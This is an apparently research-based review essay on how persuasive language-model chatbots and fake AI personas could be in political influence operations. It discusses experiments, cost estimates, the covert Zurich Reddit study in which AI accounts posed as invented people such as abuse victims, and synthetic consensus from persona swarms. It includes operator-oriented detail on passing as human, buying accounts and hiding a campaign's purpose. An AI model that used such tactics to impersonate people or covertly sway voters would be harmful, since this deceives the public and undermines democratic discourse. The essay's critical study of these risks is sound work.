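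Part of the confusion is that "personalisation" can mean either using a person's profile, for example by telling a 60-year-old about pensions, or answering what the person has just said, which nearly every conversation involves. Someone who says a carbon tax would ruin farmers probably wants to hear about farmers, whatever their age. In the US experiment, chatbots that responded more closely to people's own arguments were more persuasive, although this is a correlation.

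On this evidence, an operator would gain about five times as much from better instructions as from a profile of each target. Personalisation may still be worth doing, because a model can read someone's public posts at almost no cost. None of these experiments gave a model months of private conversations, so they can't rule out a larger benefit from knowing someone very well.

### Single messages and human persuaders

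Many posts by fake personas are single messages that never lead to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because some people in their study only read a 200-word argument. Reading GPT-4.5's argument moved people 6.9 points, about two thirds of the 10.5 points from a conversation with it. For GPT-4o, the written argument moved people 6.1 points and a conversation added another 2.9. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that written messages changed people's views, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their study was much smaller.

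So most of the effect remains without a conversation, if people read the message. Participants in these studies had agreed to read 200 words about politics, several times the length of a typical post on X.

The best comparison with human persuaders comes from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss one of ten British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included random online workers, the best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The top performers could win £1,000.

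| Persuader | Average effect, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI beat the human debaters on all ten topics, and no individual debater had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. The coaching let debaters practise against the same AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

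Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to about 50 words at a time, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This fits the idea that models persuade by supplying more information, although the limits also changed how long people waited and how fluent the AI seemed.

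A fake persona needs similar limits, because an account that answers every comment with 300 words in under a second is obviously not a person. So the figure of about 9.7 points is more relevant to influence operations than the 13 or 14. It is still about twice the effect of a random online worker, who probably resembles a paid troll more than a world champion debater does. If these results carry over to social media, an operator can use a model to run thousands of excellent debaters for less than the cost of a few mediocre ones.

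In all these experiments, people may have changed their answers to be polite or because they could tell what the researchers expected. The same study includes some evidence against this. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Giving to a well-known charity isn't the same as changing sides in politics, but it takes more commitment than moving a slider on a survey.

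People in most of these studies also knew they were talking to an AI, whereas a persona pretends to be human. This may not matter much. In their replies to the referees, Lin's team cites other experiments in which people changed their beliefs about as much whether researchers described the other side as a human or an AI. Apparent bias can matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. A persona probably gains more from hiding who pays for it than from hiding that it is software.

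### How long the effects last

The American participants in Lin's study answered the same questions again more than a month later. For every point they had moved just after the conversation, about 0.34 points remained (interval 0.23 to 0.44), which is the source of the widely reported finding that a third of the effect lasted. About 16% of participants did not return, and if the conversation had no lasting effect on any of them, the share of the effect that lasted falls to a quarter.

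That method follows individuals and assumes that their first change of mind came from the chatbot. A simpler test compares everyone who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot with everyone who talked to the pro-Harris one. After a month, the gap between those groups was about 26% of its original size, or roughly three quarters of a point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, but the chatbots no longer affected whether people said they would vote for Trump. The study had too few people to measure such small effects well.

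The evidence that effects last is stronger for other subjects. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Velez and colleagues had nearly 3,000 people discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented social media more positively to some of them. The effect was 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later, so about 60% remained. The effects of Costello's conversations about conspiracy theories persisted most, perhaps because people rarely hear equally detailed arguments for those theories afterwards.

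On political subjects, between a third and a half of the effect probably remains after a month. It lasts longer than the effect of Rick Perry's television adverts did, but an operator would still lose much of it by election day unless its personas kept talking to people.

### Have newer models become more persuasive?

The models in the two December 2025 studies are now well out of date. Newer models seem more persuasive, but the improvement has been modest compared with their progress in mathematics or programming.

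Chen, Kalla and Le have some of the best evidence that language models are becoming more persuasive, because all three had already worked on a similar experiment with the older Claude 3.5. That model was about as persuasive as a campaign advert. In August 2025, they tested four newer models on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Talking to one of the models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert from the earlier experiment.

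In November 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. This time the models always argued against the participant's own view, so the results are not directly comparable with August's, but Grok 4 took part in both rounds and allows a rough comparison. Claude's effect was about 3 points larger than Grok's on each issue in August, and 6 or 7 points larger in November. OpenAI's model was roughly equal to Grok in August and about 4 points ahead in November, while Google's gained only a point or so relative to Grok. The margin of error on each of these gains could be as much as five points, so they suggest progress but don't prove it for any one company.

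*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that more capable models are more persuasive, with reasoning models doing best. Weaker models sometimes backfired and strengthened people's original opinions. In the *Science* study, size did not reliably predict which commercial model would persuade best. These findings are compatible because a company can make a model more capable or more persuasive through post-training without making it larger.

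The 2026 comparison with debaters included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It found effects of 13 to 14 points, compared with 11.8 points for the best standard model in the *Science* study. But the debaters had picked ten proposals they expected to argue well, whereas the *Science* study covered 707 issues, some of which must have been much harder to argue. The difference is small enough that the choice of topics could explain all of it.

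The most recent measurement is from September 2026. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. At the end of the study, some users talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated a question about paying $1,500 a month as a vote, the conversation changed the share on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. That is about the same as the effect on college fees a year earlier. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it.

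Models may be getting more persuasive only slowly because much of what limits persuasion doesn't depend on the model. A better model can find a better argument about Trump, but it can't erase the opinions voters already have of him. The companies had released stronger models by the time these results came out, and those could be more persuasive. In the same study, however, eight weeks with a chatbot that brought up basic income only when it fitted the conversation had about a tenth of the effect of the single open argument.

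## Would those effects reach people outside an experiment?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to read every message. On social media, a persona's reply appears among unrelated posts, and most people scroll past it.

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive many messages but reject most of those that don't fit their firm opinions. People who ignore politics might be easier to persuade, but they receive few messages. Survey experiments avoid this problem by making sure everyone receives the message.

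### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They first ran two survey experiments to test whether chatbots were better than ordinary campaign material at getting people to accept a message.

In the first, 5,198 Americans talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched a video about something else. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. The chatbot raised support for helping such students by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. On the question about college fees alone, each raised the share in favour by about 13 percentage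 points at first and about 5 points at the later survey.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with video campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It covered college fees, toilets for transgender people and a conservative argument against a $15 minimum wage. Again the chatbot was about as persuasive as the adverts, which did slightly better on the five-point scale even though they took much less time.

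Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduced a lasting effect of 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 times the advert appeared. At $50 per 1,000 appearances, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

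The researchers also measured the cost of starting a conversation with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to chat, and 55 people typed something. With five cents of computing for each conversation, that came to $3.68 per person. Offering $1 for taking part brought the cost down to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, it was $2.39. If 5 people in every 100 are still persuaded a month later, each persuaded voter costs 20 times as much as a conversation, or $74 with the adverts alone, $53 with the $1 offer and $48 on Prolific.

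The chatbots are cheaper by these estimates, but the comparison favours them because the researchers kept 1% of the adverts' survey effect and 100% of the chatbots'. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The researchers also took their advert price from campaign professionals. Google's own range of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 appearances would reduce the adverts' cost per persuaded voter from $100 to between $5 and $16, even if only 1% of the effect survived.

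Chatbots' effects should arguably be discounted less than adverts', because someone who types replies must be paying some attention, while someone with an advert playing may not be watching it. But Chen and colleagues found that people who came from Meta's adverts were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific, so applying the full survey effect to them is optimistic. Chatbots are cheaper than adverts in this calculation only if about 2% or less of the adverts' effect survives outside the survey.

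A "persuaded voter" here means someone persuaded to support a policy on college fees, and a presidential vote is much harder to change. If only one conversation in 100 won a lasting vote, the cheapest method would cost $239 per vote.

### How the share of people who engage affects the cost

The $1 offer was shown to 8,253 people, at an advertising cost of about 1.2 cents per person. Only 102 of them sent the chatbot any messages, and 73 sent at least two.

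The table shows how much this share matters. It assumes that an operator also spends 1.2 cents to reach each person but doesn't pay anyone to talk, that each conversation uses five cents of computing, and that conversations persuade 5% of the people who have them.

| Share of people reached who talk to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person | The same with free computing |
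|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.17 | $3.40 | $2.40 |
| 1% | $1.25 | $25 | $24 |
| 0.1% | $12.05 | $241 | $240 |

If computing were free, the cost per persuaded person would fall by one dollar in every row, which is a tiny share of the total when few people engage. Doubling the model's persuasive effect would help more, because it would halve the cost. But a topic that one person in ten wants to discuss interests a hundred times as many people as one that appeals to one in a thousand, and no recent improvement in models has been that large.

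Low engagement also limits the total effect. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing their paid offer to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations in which the user sent at least two messages, and would persuade 57,000 voters. That is 0.04% of the audience, at a cost of roughly $4 million. The real figure could be lower, because the adverts carried a university's name and people tend to respond better to universities.

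A persona can reply to people who are already arguing on X instead of recruiting them to a chat window. Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than using chatbots. But a persona's reply has to be short, the other person may not answer, and the persona can't pay them to read it.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows what happens at each of Zaller's two steps. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot about anything they liked. The chatbot argued about universal basic income only when the subject fitted the conversation. The researchers chose basic income partly because it is relevant to jobs, money and the effects of AI on work, and they expected nearly everyone to hear about it.

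After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot had done so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to 60%. Over the whole period, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

The argument also had little effect on the people who heard it. The average effect of 0.034 SD includes people who never heard the argument. Being assigned to the persuasive chatbot raised the share who heard it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for an open argument. If the only problem had been that too few people heard the argument, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD.

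Even people who heard the argument heard little of it. The chatbot's sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when it argued openly. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

People who used the persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. These differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 SD, but they were larger than the effect on opinion.

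A persona can find an audience more easily than this chatbot could, because it can search for people discussing basic income instead of waiting for someone to mention rent. But Zaller's theory suggests that these people will often have firm opinions already. The average post is also closer in length to the chatbot's 54 words than to a full debate, and it comes from a stranger on X rather than a chatbot that has spent a month helping the reader plan trips.

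Another recent field experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave $1 Reddit awards to inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. The awards came from either an account that looked human or one openly identified as a bot. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the post had won a lottery. A control group got nothing.

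The awards did not make people post more in the next 12 hours, and users who won the bot's lottery posted less. That drop may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. A small gift from a stranger is also a much weaker influence than an argument, and the researchers avoided political forums. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will change their behaviour whenever an account gives them some attention.

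### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a field test of automated personas is the University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary, describes how the accounts worked. Software first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. The first kind used only the post, while the second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and another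 model picked the best. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in four months. The researchers left out 583 that someone had since deleted and counted deltas on the other 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
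| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The first two kinds of AI reply did better than nearly all the forum's most successful human users, so the AI was probably very good at writing comments that this forum rewards. But the results are weak evidence that it changed people's opinions.

A delta doesn't measure opinion. In an example from the draft, someone argues that teachers of subjects with staff shortages should earn more, then awards a delta to a commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored", but may still support the higher pay. Nobody asked the posters how strongly they held their views before and after, or contacted them a month later. The award is also public, so some people may give it out of politeness.

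The people who replied aren't a proper control group either, because the researchers randomized which kind of AI reply a post got, but not whether a human or an AI replied. The 3% figure for humans covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who arrived late or wrote a careless sentence. The AI usually replied within about 15 minutes of being given a post, and always with the best of 16 drafts. The researchers say their results held after they adjusted for speed, but they could not adjust for everything that made people choose one post over another.

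Another problem is that 55% of the posts were deleted. The forum's moderators remove posts whose authors don't join the discussion or seem unwilling to reconsider, so the authors who remained were probably more open to persuasion than average. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that some of them may have been bots, but don't estimate how many.

The accounts also lied about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses 1,532 of the comments and finds that 43% claimed some personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. A comment from a supposed trauma counsellor may be persuasive because of its argument or because of the invented career. The experiment can't separate the two effects, although only their combined effect matters for an actual influence operation.

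Most importantly, the experiment almost guaranteed that people would see the message. The posters had asked strangers to argue with them and were expected to read the replies. Even so, more than four in five did not award the AI a delta.

The comparison between the AI replies is better evidence because the researchers randomised it. The personal details added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Profiles of the listener also added little in controlled experiments.

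### The ethical dispute

The Zurich team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. Their announcement, copied in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists some of the invented identities, including a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission for the experiment.

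The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that people on the forum had asked for opposing arguments and that the subject was important enough to justify it. In their draft, they warned that malicious groups could use the same methods to interfere in elections. They said they had checked each comment for harm, but one account still posted a detailed story about being sexually abused at 15.

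Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. The moderators complained that the team's ethics commission had approved general, values-based arguments, and that the team then switched to personalised ones without asking again. Alpert and Adams report that the researchers falsely told the models that the users had consented.

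OpenAI had studied part of the question in a less harmful way, by downloading a copy of the forum's discussions and paying testers to judge the arguments. That method can't show how people respond to an account they believe is human, so the Zurich team was right that its experiment could teach something new, but it is hard to see why the experiment had to include fake abuse victims.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The ethics commission promised to consult communities before similar studies. A covert experiment with better measurements is therefore unlikely, at least from a university.

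### Does it help to hide that the speaker is an AI?

Hiding that the speaker is an AI makes little difference to how persuasive its argument is once people are reading it. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had half of the chatbots claim to be another human participant. The difference in persuasion between these chatbots and the openly artificial ones was 0.00 on the five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Some participants may not have believed the claim.

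Labels on written messages don't seem to matter much either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments that were attributed to an AI expert, attributed to a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the label made no significant difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a similar result for 955 people who discussed a doubtful belief with GPT-4o.

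Knowing the purpose of a message matters more than knowing that it comes from an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no label and 13.1 when a prominent label said it was an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group that also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

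The plain label could hardly have mattered in that experiment, because at least 98% of the people without a label also knew they were talking to an AI. People who see a persona's posts in a feed, by contrast, may not know that an AI wrote them. But hiding a campaign's purpose clearly helps it, and human trolls can hide it just as well.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages. On X, a person who learns that an account works for a campaign can block it, so disclosure might reduce the account's influence by much more than half. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot makers to tell people they are talking to an AI. The law doesn't require them to disclose the chatbot's purpose, and a covert operator would probably ignore it.

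Seeming human may still help a persona start a conversation. In Oda and colleagues' experiment, people were significantly more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot, though both had given them the same award. If this also applies to politics, a human disguise would get an argument to more people without making each person more likely to accept it. The disguise also keeps the account online in places that ban bots, such as r/ChangeMyView.

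### What has become cheap and what hasn't

Language models have made the text itself almost free. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that debating everyone in a town of 50,000 people would cost about $50, or a tenth of a cent each, if they could all be reached online. Translation and replies cost little more, since the same model does both. A human troll spending five minutes on each debate would need more than 4,000 hours.

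New accounts are also cheap, as they were before language models. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. At the American price, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost $2,600. However, when the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another.

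Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by an average of 12% and 15% in the month before national elections. Researchers who tracked the prices suspect that influence operations were buying the accounts. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's election.

A new account has no followers, and real followers cost much more than fake ones. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) examined 25,404 advertisements for established social media accounts on one marketplace. The YouTube channels had 823 million subscribers and a combined asking price of $160.4 million, or about $195 per 1,000 subscribers. An earlier study put the price of 1,000 fake subscribers at $16.52. Some sellers wanted more than $1 million for one account, but sales with a disclosed price averaged about $730, so the asking prices exaggerate what buyers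 pay. A bought audience may still not be worth much to a political campaign, because people who subscribed to a channel for cooking videos can leave when it starts posting about immigration.

Fake popularity is far cheaper. The University of Cambridge page cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. The fake views might make the post look popular, but none of them comes from a voter reading it.

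An operator also has to keep its accounts from being removed. Facebook alone removed more than a billion fake accounts in 2021, according to *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025). That figure doesn't measure how many survived. Removing an account an hour after it opens does little harm to an operator who can replace it for a few cents. Losing an account with a long history and real followers does much more harm, because a language model can write new posts immediately but can't make people follow a new account.

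In the Reddit experiment, the automated personas' writing apparently fooled readers, but the platform could still find many of the accounts. The Zurich researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that their comments were AI-generated. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though it is unclear when. The other 13 were still active when the moderators published their list.

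The cost of reaching people has not fallen as much as the cost of writing posts. In the experiment that used Meta adverts, finding someone willing to talk accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 cost of each conversation. Advertising prices also tend to rise before a big election because campaigns bid against each other for the same voters. Personas can post without paying for adverts, but their posts still compete for attention with those adverts and with posts from everyone else who can now write a thousand for almost nothing.

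## Does apparent agreement among many personas change minds?

An operator with ten thousand personas can repeat an argument and also make it seem widely shared. Schroeder and colleagues warned about this synthetic consensus in *Science* in January 2026. In UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), Schroeder calls it "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale".

### The argument and the evidence for each step

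The argument starts with one operator running thousands of personas. Software maps who talks to whom online, and the personas join the communities that look most receptive. They use the local slang and post at irregular hours, so they are hard to detect. They also test which posts get a response, perhaps through millions of small trials, and copy the successful ones. Personas in unrelated communities then express the same view and like posts that support it. Real members see the view coming from people who seem unconnected and conclude that most people hold it. They move towards it and pass it on to their friends.

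The Reddit experiment supports the first part of this, since users apparently mistook its automated accounts for people. But those accounts mostly answered strangers' posts. Nobody has shown that a persona can become a trusted member of a community, and the study on infiltration that Schroeder and colleagues cite is a computer simulation.

Choosing the best of several drafts made language models more persuasive, so personas might also improve by trial and error. But an operator on X would have to judge the drafts by likes, replies and shares rather than by measured changes in opinion.

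The last step, in which apparent agreement changes minds, matters most. The *Science* article states, without citing a study, that citizens "update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence". Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people follow majorities, but little of it concerns strangers' posts in a feed. The article does call its accounts of how swarms could cause harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms work. Nine months later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still listed testing the effects of swarms as a research priority.

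### Why campaign experiments might miss this effect

Most of the experiments behind the minimal-effects finding tested messages from campaigns that people could identify. A Republican who receives a Democratic leaflet in October has probably heard its arguments already, and knows why the Democrats sent it. But if the other members of his hunting forum seem to be giving up on the Republican candidate one by one, he is learning something new from people with no obvious reason to mislead him. Campaign messages work better when they tell people something new, so this might persuade him even if another advert would not.

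These experiments also don't change what the community appears to think. A leaflet sent to half a town doesn't alter what people on the local forum seem to think, so measuring the leaflet's effect can't show what would happen if personas changed that impression.

So the record on leaflets and adverts neither rules out a large effect from synthetic consensus nor gives reason to expect one. The Internet Research Agency's trolls also posed as independent citizens, and the survey of Twitter users found no measurable effect on opinion. Schroeder and colleagues think the agency's dependence on human labour held it back. But its greatest problem was probably reach, since most people in that survey had too few troll posts in their feeds for the trolls to look like a majority.

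### Following a group in a room

The best-known experiments on conformity are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s. Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were actors, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, the students gave a wrong answer about 37% of the time.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 202 people, mostly students, at a Swiss university. Each joined a group with five actors. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% when participants earned a franc for each correct answer.

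The actors in this experiment also answered five political questions. 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the actors all said so, compared with 29% when the actors all said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points, far more than the effect of any advert or chatbot on a political choice in the earlier sections.

Part of the difference arises because the two sets of actors pushed people in opposite directions. If they were equally influential, each moved people by about 19 points. Participants also had to answer aloud in front of the group, and nobody asked them again in private, so some may have said yes to avoid an awkward moment. The questions were also mild, and many students had probably never thought about the powers of the employers' association.

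Some older evidence suggests that people also follow groups in private. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which participants answered anonymously. Among those under group pressure, 58% agreed that a society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. The two groups had only 50 and 40 people, so the 39-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, but it is too large to be due to chance.

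Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018) reports an experiment with 58 participants. After a face-to-face discussion with people who disagreed with them, 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue, compared with 8% of those who only read opposing information. The paper also cites earlier research in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they met a group that unanimously opposed them.

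Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. Normative influence is the wish to fit in, and informational influence is treating other people's opinions as evidence. Participants in Asch's conformity experiments felt both. Someone who reads X without posting has nobody to disappoint, so personas have to rely mainly on informational influence unless they can draw that person into a conversation.

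### Votes and comments from strangers

Experiments on websites are closer to what personas would do. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied a news site similar to Reddit, where they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by an average of 25%. Later readers tended to correct the score after a false downvote.

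These are relative figures. If 50 in every 1,000 readers would normally have upvoted a comment, a 32% increase makes it 66. The effect also depended on the topic, and a reader can upvote a comment about taxes without changing their mind about taxes. But an early vote can make a post more visible, and operators can use personas to supply early votes very cheaply.

The best recent evidence on comments is Donati and Song's *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026). They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to show its posts to about a million Facebook users. They randomly varied whether a post appeared with no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones or one of each. Real Facebook users had written all the comments. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, and clicks on the link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect.

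Donati and Song then ran a survey experiment to test how reading the comments affected people's views. Opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. So a few unknown commenters can change both opinions and donations, but the experiment doesn't show that their apparent numbers were the reason, because the comments also contained arguments and criticism.

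In the field experiment on Facebook, people could see which side the comments took only if they clicked to expand the post. About 3 in 1,000 did, so nearly everyone scrolled past without learning what the commenters thought. Most people would likewise miss comments that personas left under a post.

The two experiments also suggest that operators can be misled if they judge success by engagement. Hostile comments made the organisation's posts look more successful on Facebook but turned survey participants against its message. A swarm that optimised its posts for clicks might likewise turn people against its own cause.

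### Changing what people think others believe

Comments could also work by giving a false idea of what the public thinks. Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested this with astroturfing, or faked grassroots support, in *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions* (University of Passau). They found that a few forged comments were enough to bias readers' estimates of public opinion in the intended direction. In a related experiment, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle showed 2,353 people pro-Russian astroturfing comments and found that these could also change readers' own opinions (*The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, 2021).

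Studies that correct mistaken beliefs about what other people think can separate the effect of apparent agreement from the effect of arguments. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women's right to work outside the home but greatly underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Those men were about nine percentage points more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

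The men received no new argument about women's work, so their beliefs about other men must have made the difference. This is good evidence for the last step of the swarm argument, but the information was true and came from researchers whom the men had reason to trust. Most of the men also already held the view in private, so they only needed to learn that they could act on it safely. On this evidence, a false consensus would be most useful to an operator when many people already hold an opinion they are afraid to express. It would probably do much less to persuade a committed Democrat to vote Republican.

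### Several AI agents and one person

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that vary only the number of agents. In it, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone heard the same arguments, divided among the agents when there was more than one. When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away from it.

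The difference is fairly large, but with about 30 people in each group it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1 points. Five agents did no better than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments. The number of agents also mattered for only one of the two topics. Participants knew they were talking to AI, so they had little reason to treat five agents as five independent sources. Personas that pass as human might have more influence, or people might find pressure from a group of them just as annoying.

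The effect of apparent agreement also seems to depend on the subject. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss one question of fact and one of values with three agents. In some groups, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In others, one opposed and two agreed, or the supporters changed sides one after the other. Unanimous opposition changed people's answers fastest on questions of fact. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Elections involve both, but automated personas could probably convince people of a false claim about crime figures more easily than they could change people's views on abortion.

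Participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected them of coordinating, and some became more certain of their original opinion. This is a reason to expect modern personas to do better than the bots of the 2010s, which repeated the same text. But even varied personas may look suspicious if they all reach the same conclusion in the same week.

An operator could also have one persona pretend to be persuaded by another. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people listened to one AI agent try to persuade another. They changed their own attitudes more when the second agent gave in than when it held out. Adding more agents was not enough to make a conversation persuasive, because the agents' behavior also mattered.

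### A model of people falling silent

A small number of personas could have a large effect if real people amplified it. In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described one way this could happen, which she called the spiral of silence. People who feel outnumbered stop speaking because they fear isolation. Their side then looks even smaller, so more of them go quiet.

Here is a simple version with made-up numbers. A town of 1,000 people is evenly divided over a new dam, and everyone posts about it once a week. An operator adds 20 personas who all support the dam. In the first week, people see 520 posts for the dam and 500 against, so opponents have 49% of the posts. Suppose opponents react to being in the minority of posts as follows: for each percentage point their share falls below half, a fixed percentage of them stay silent the following week. The table shows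 how many still post if that percentage is 2 or 6.

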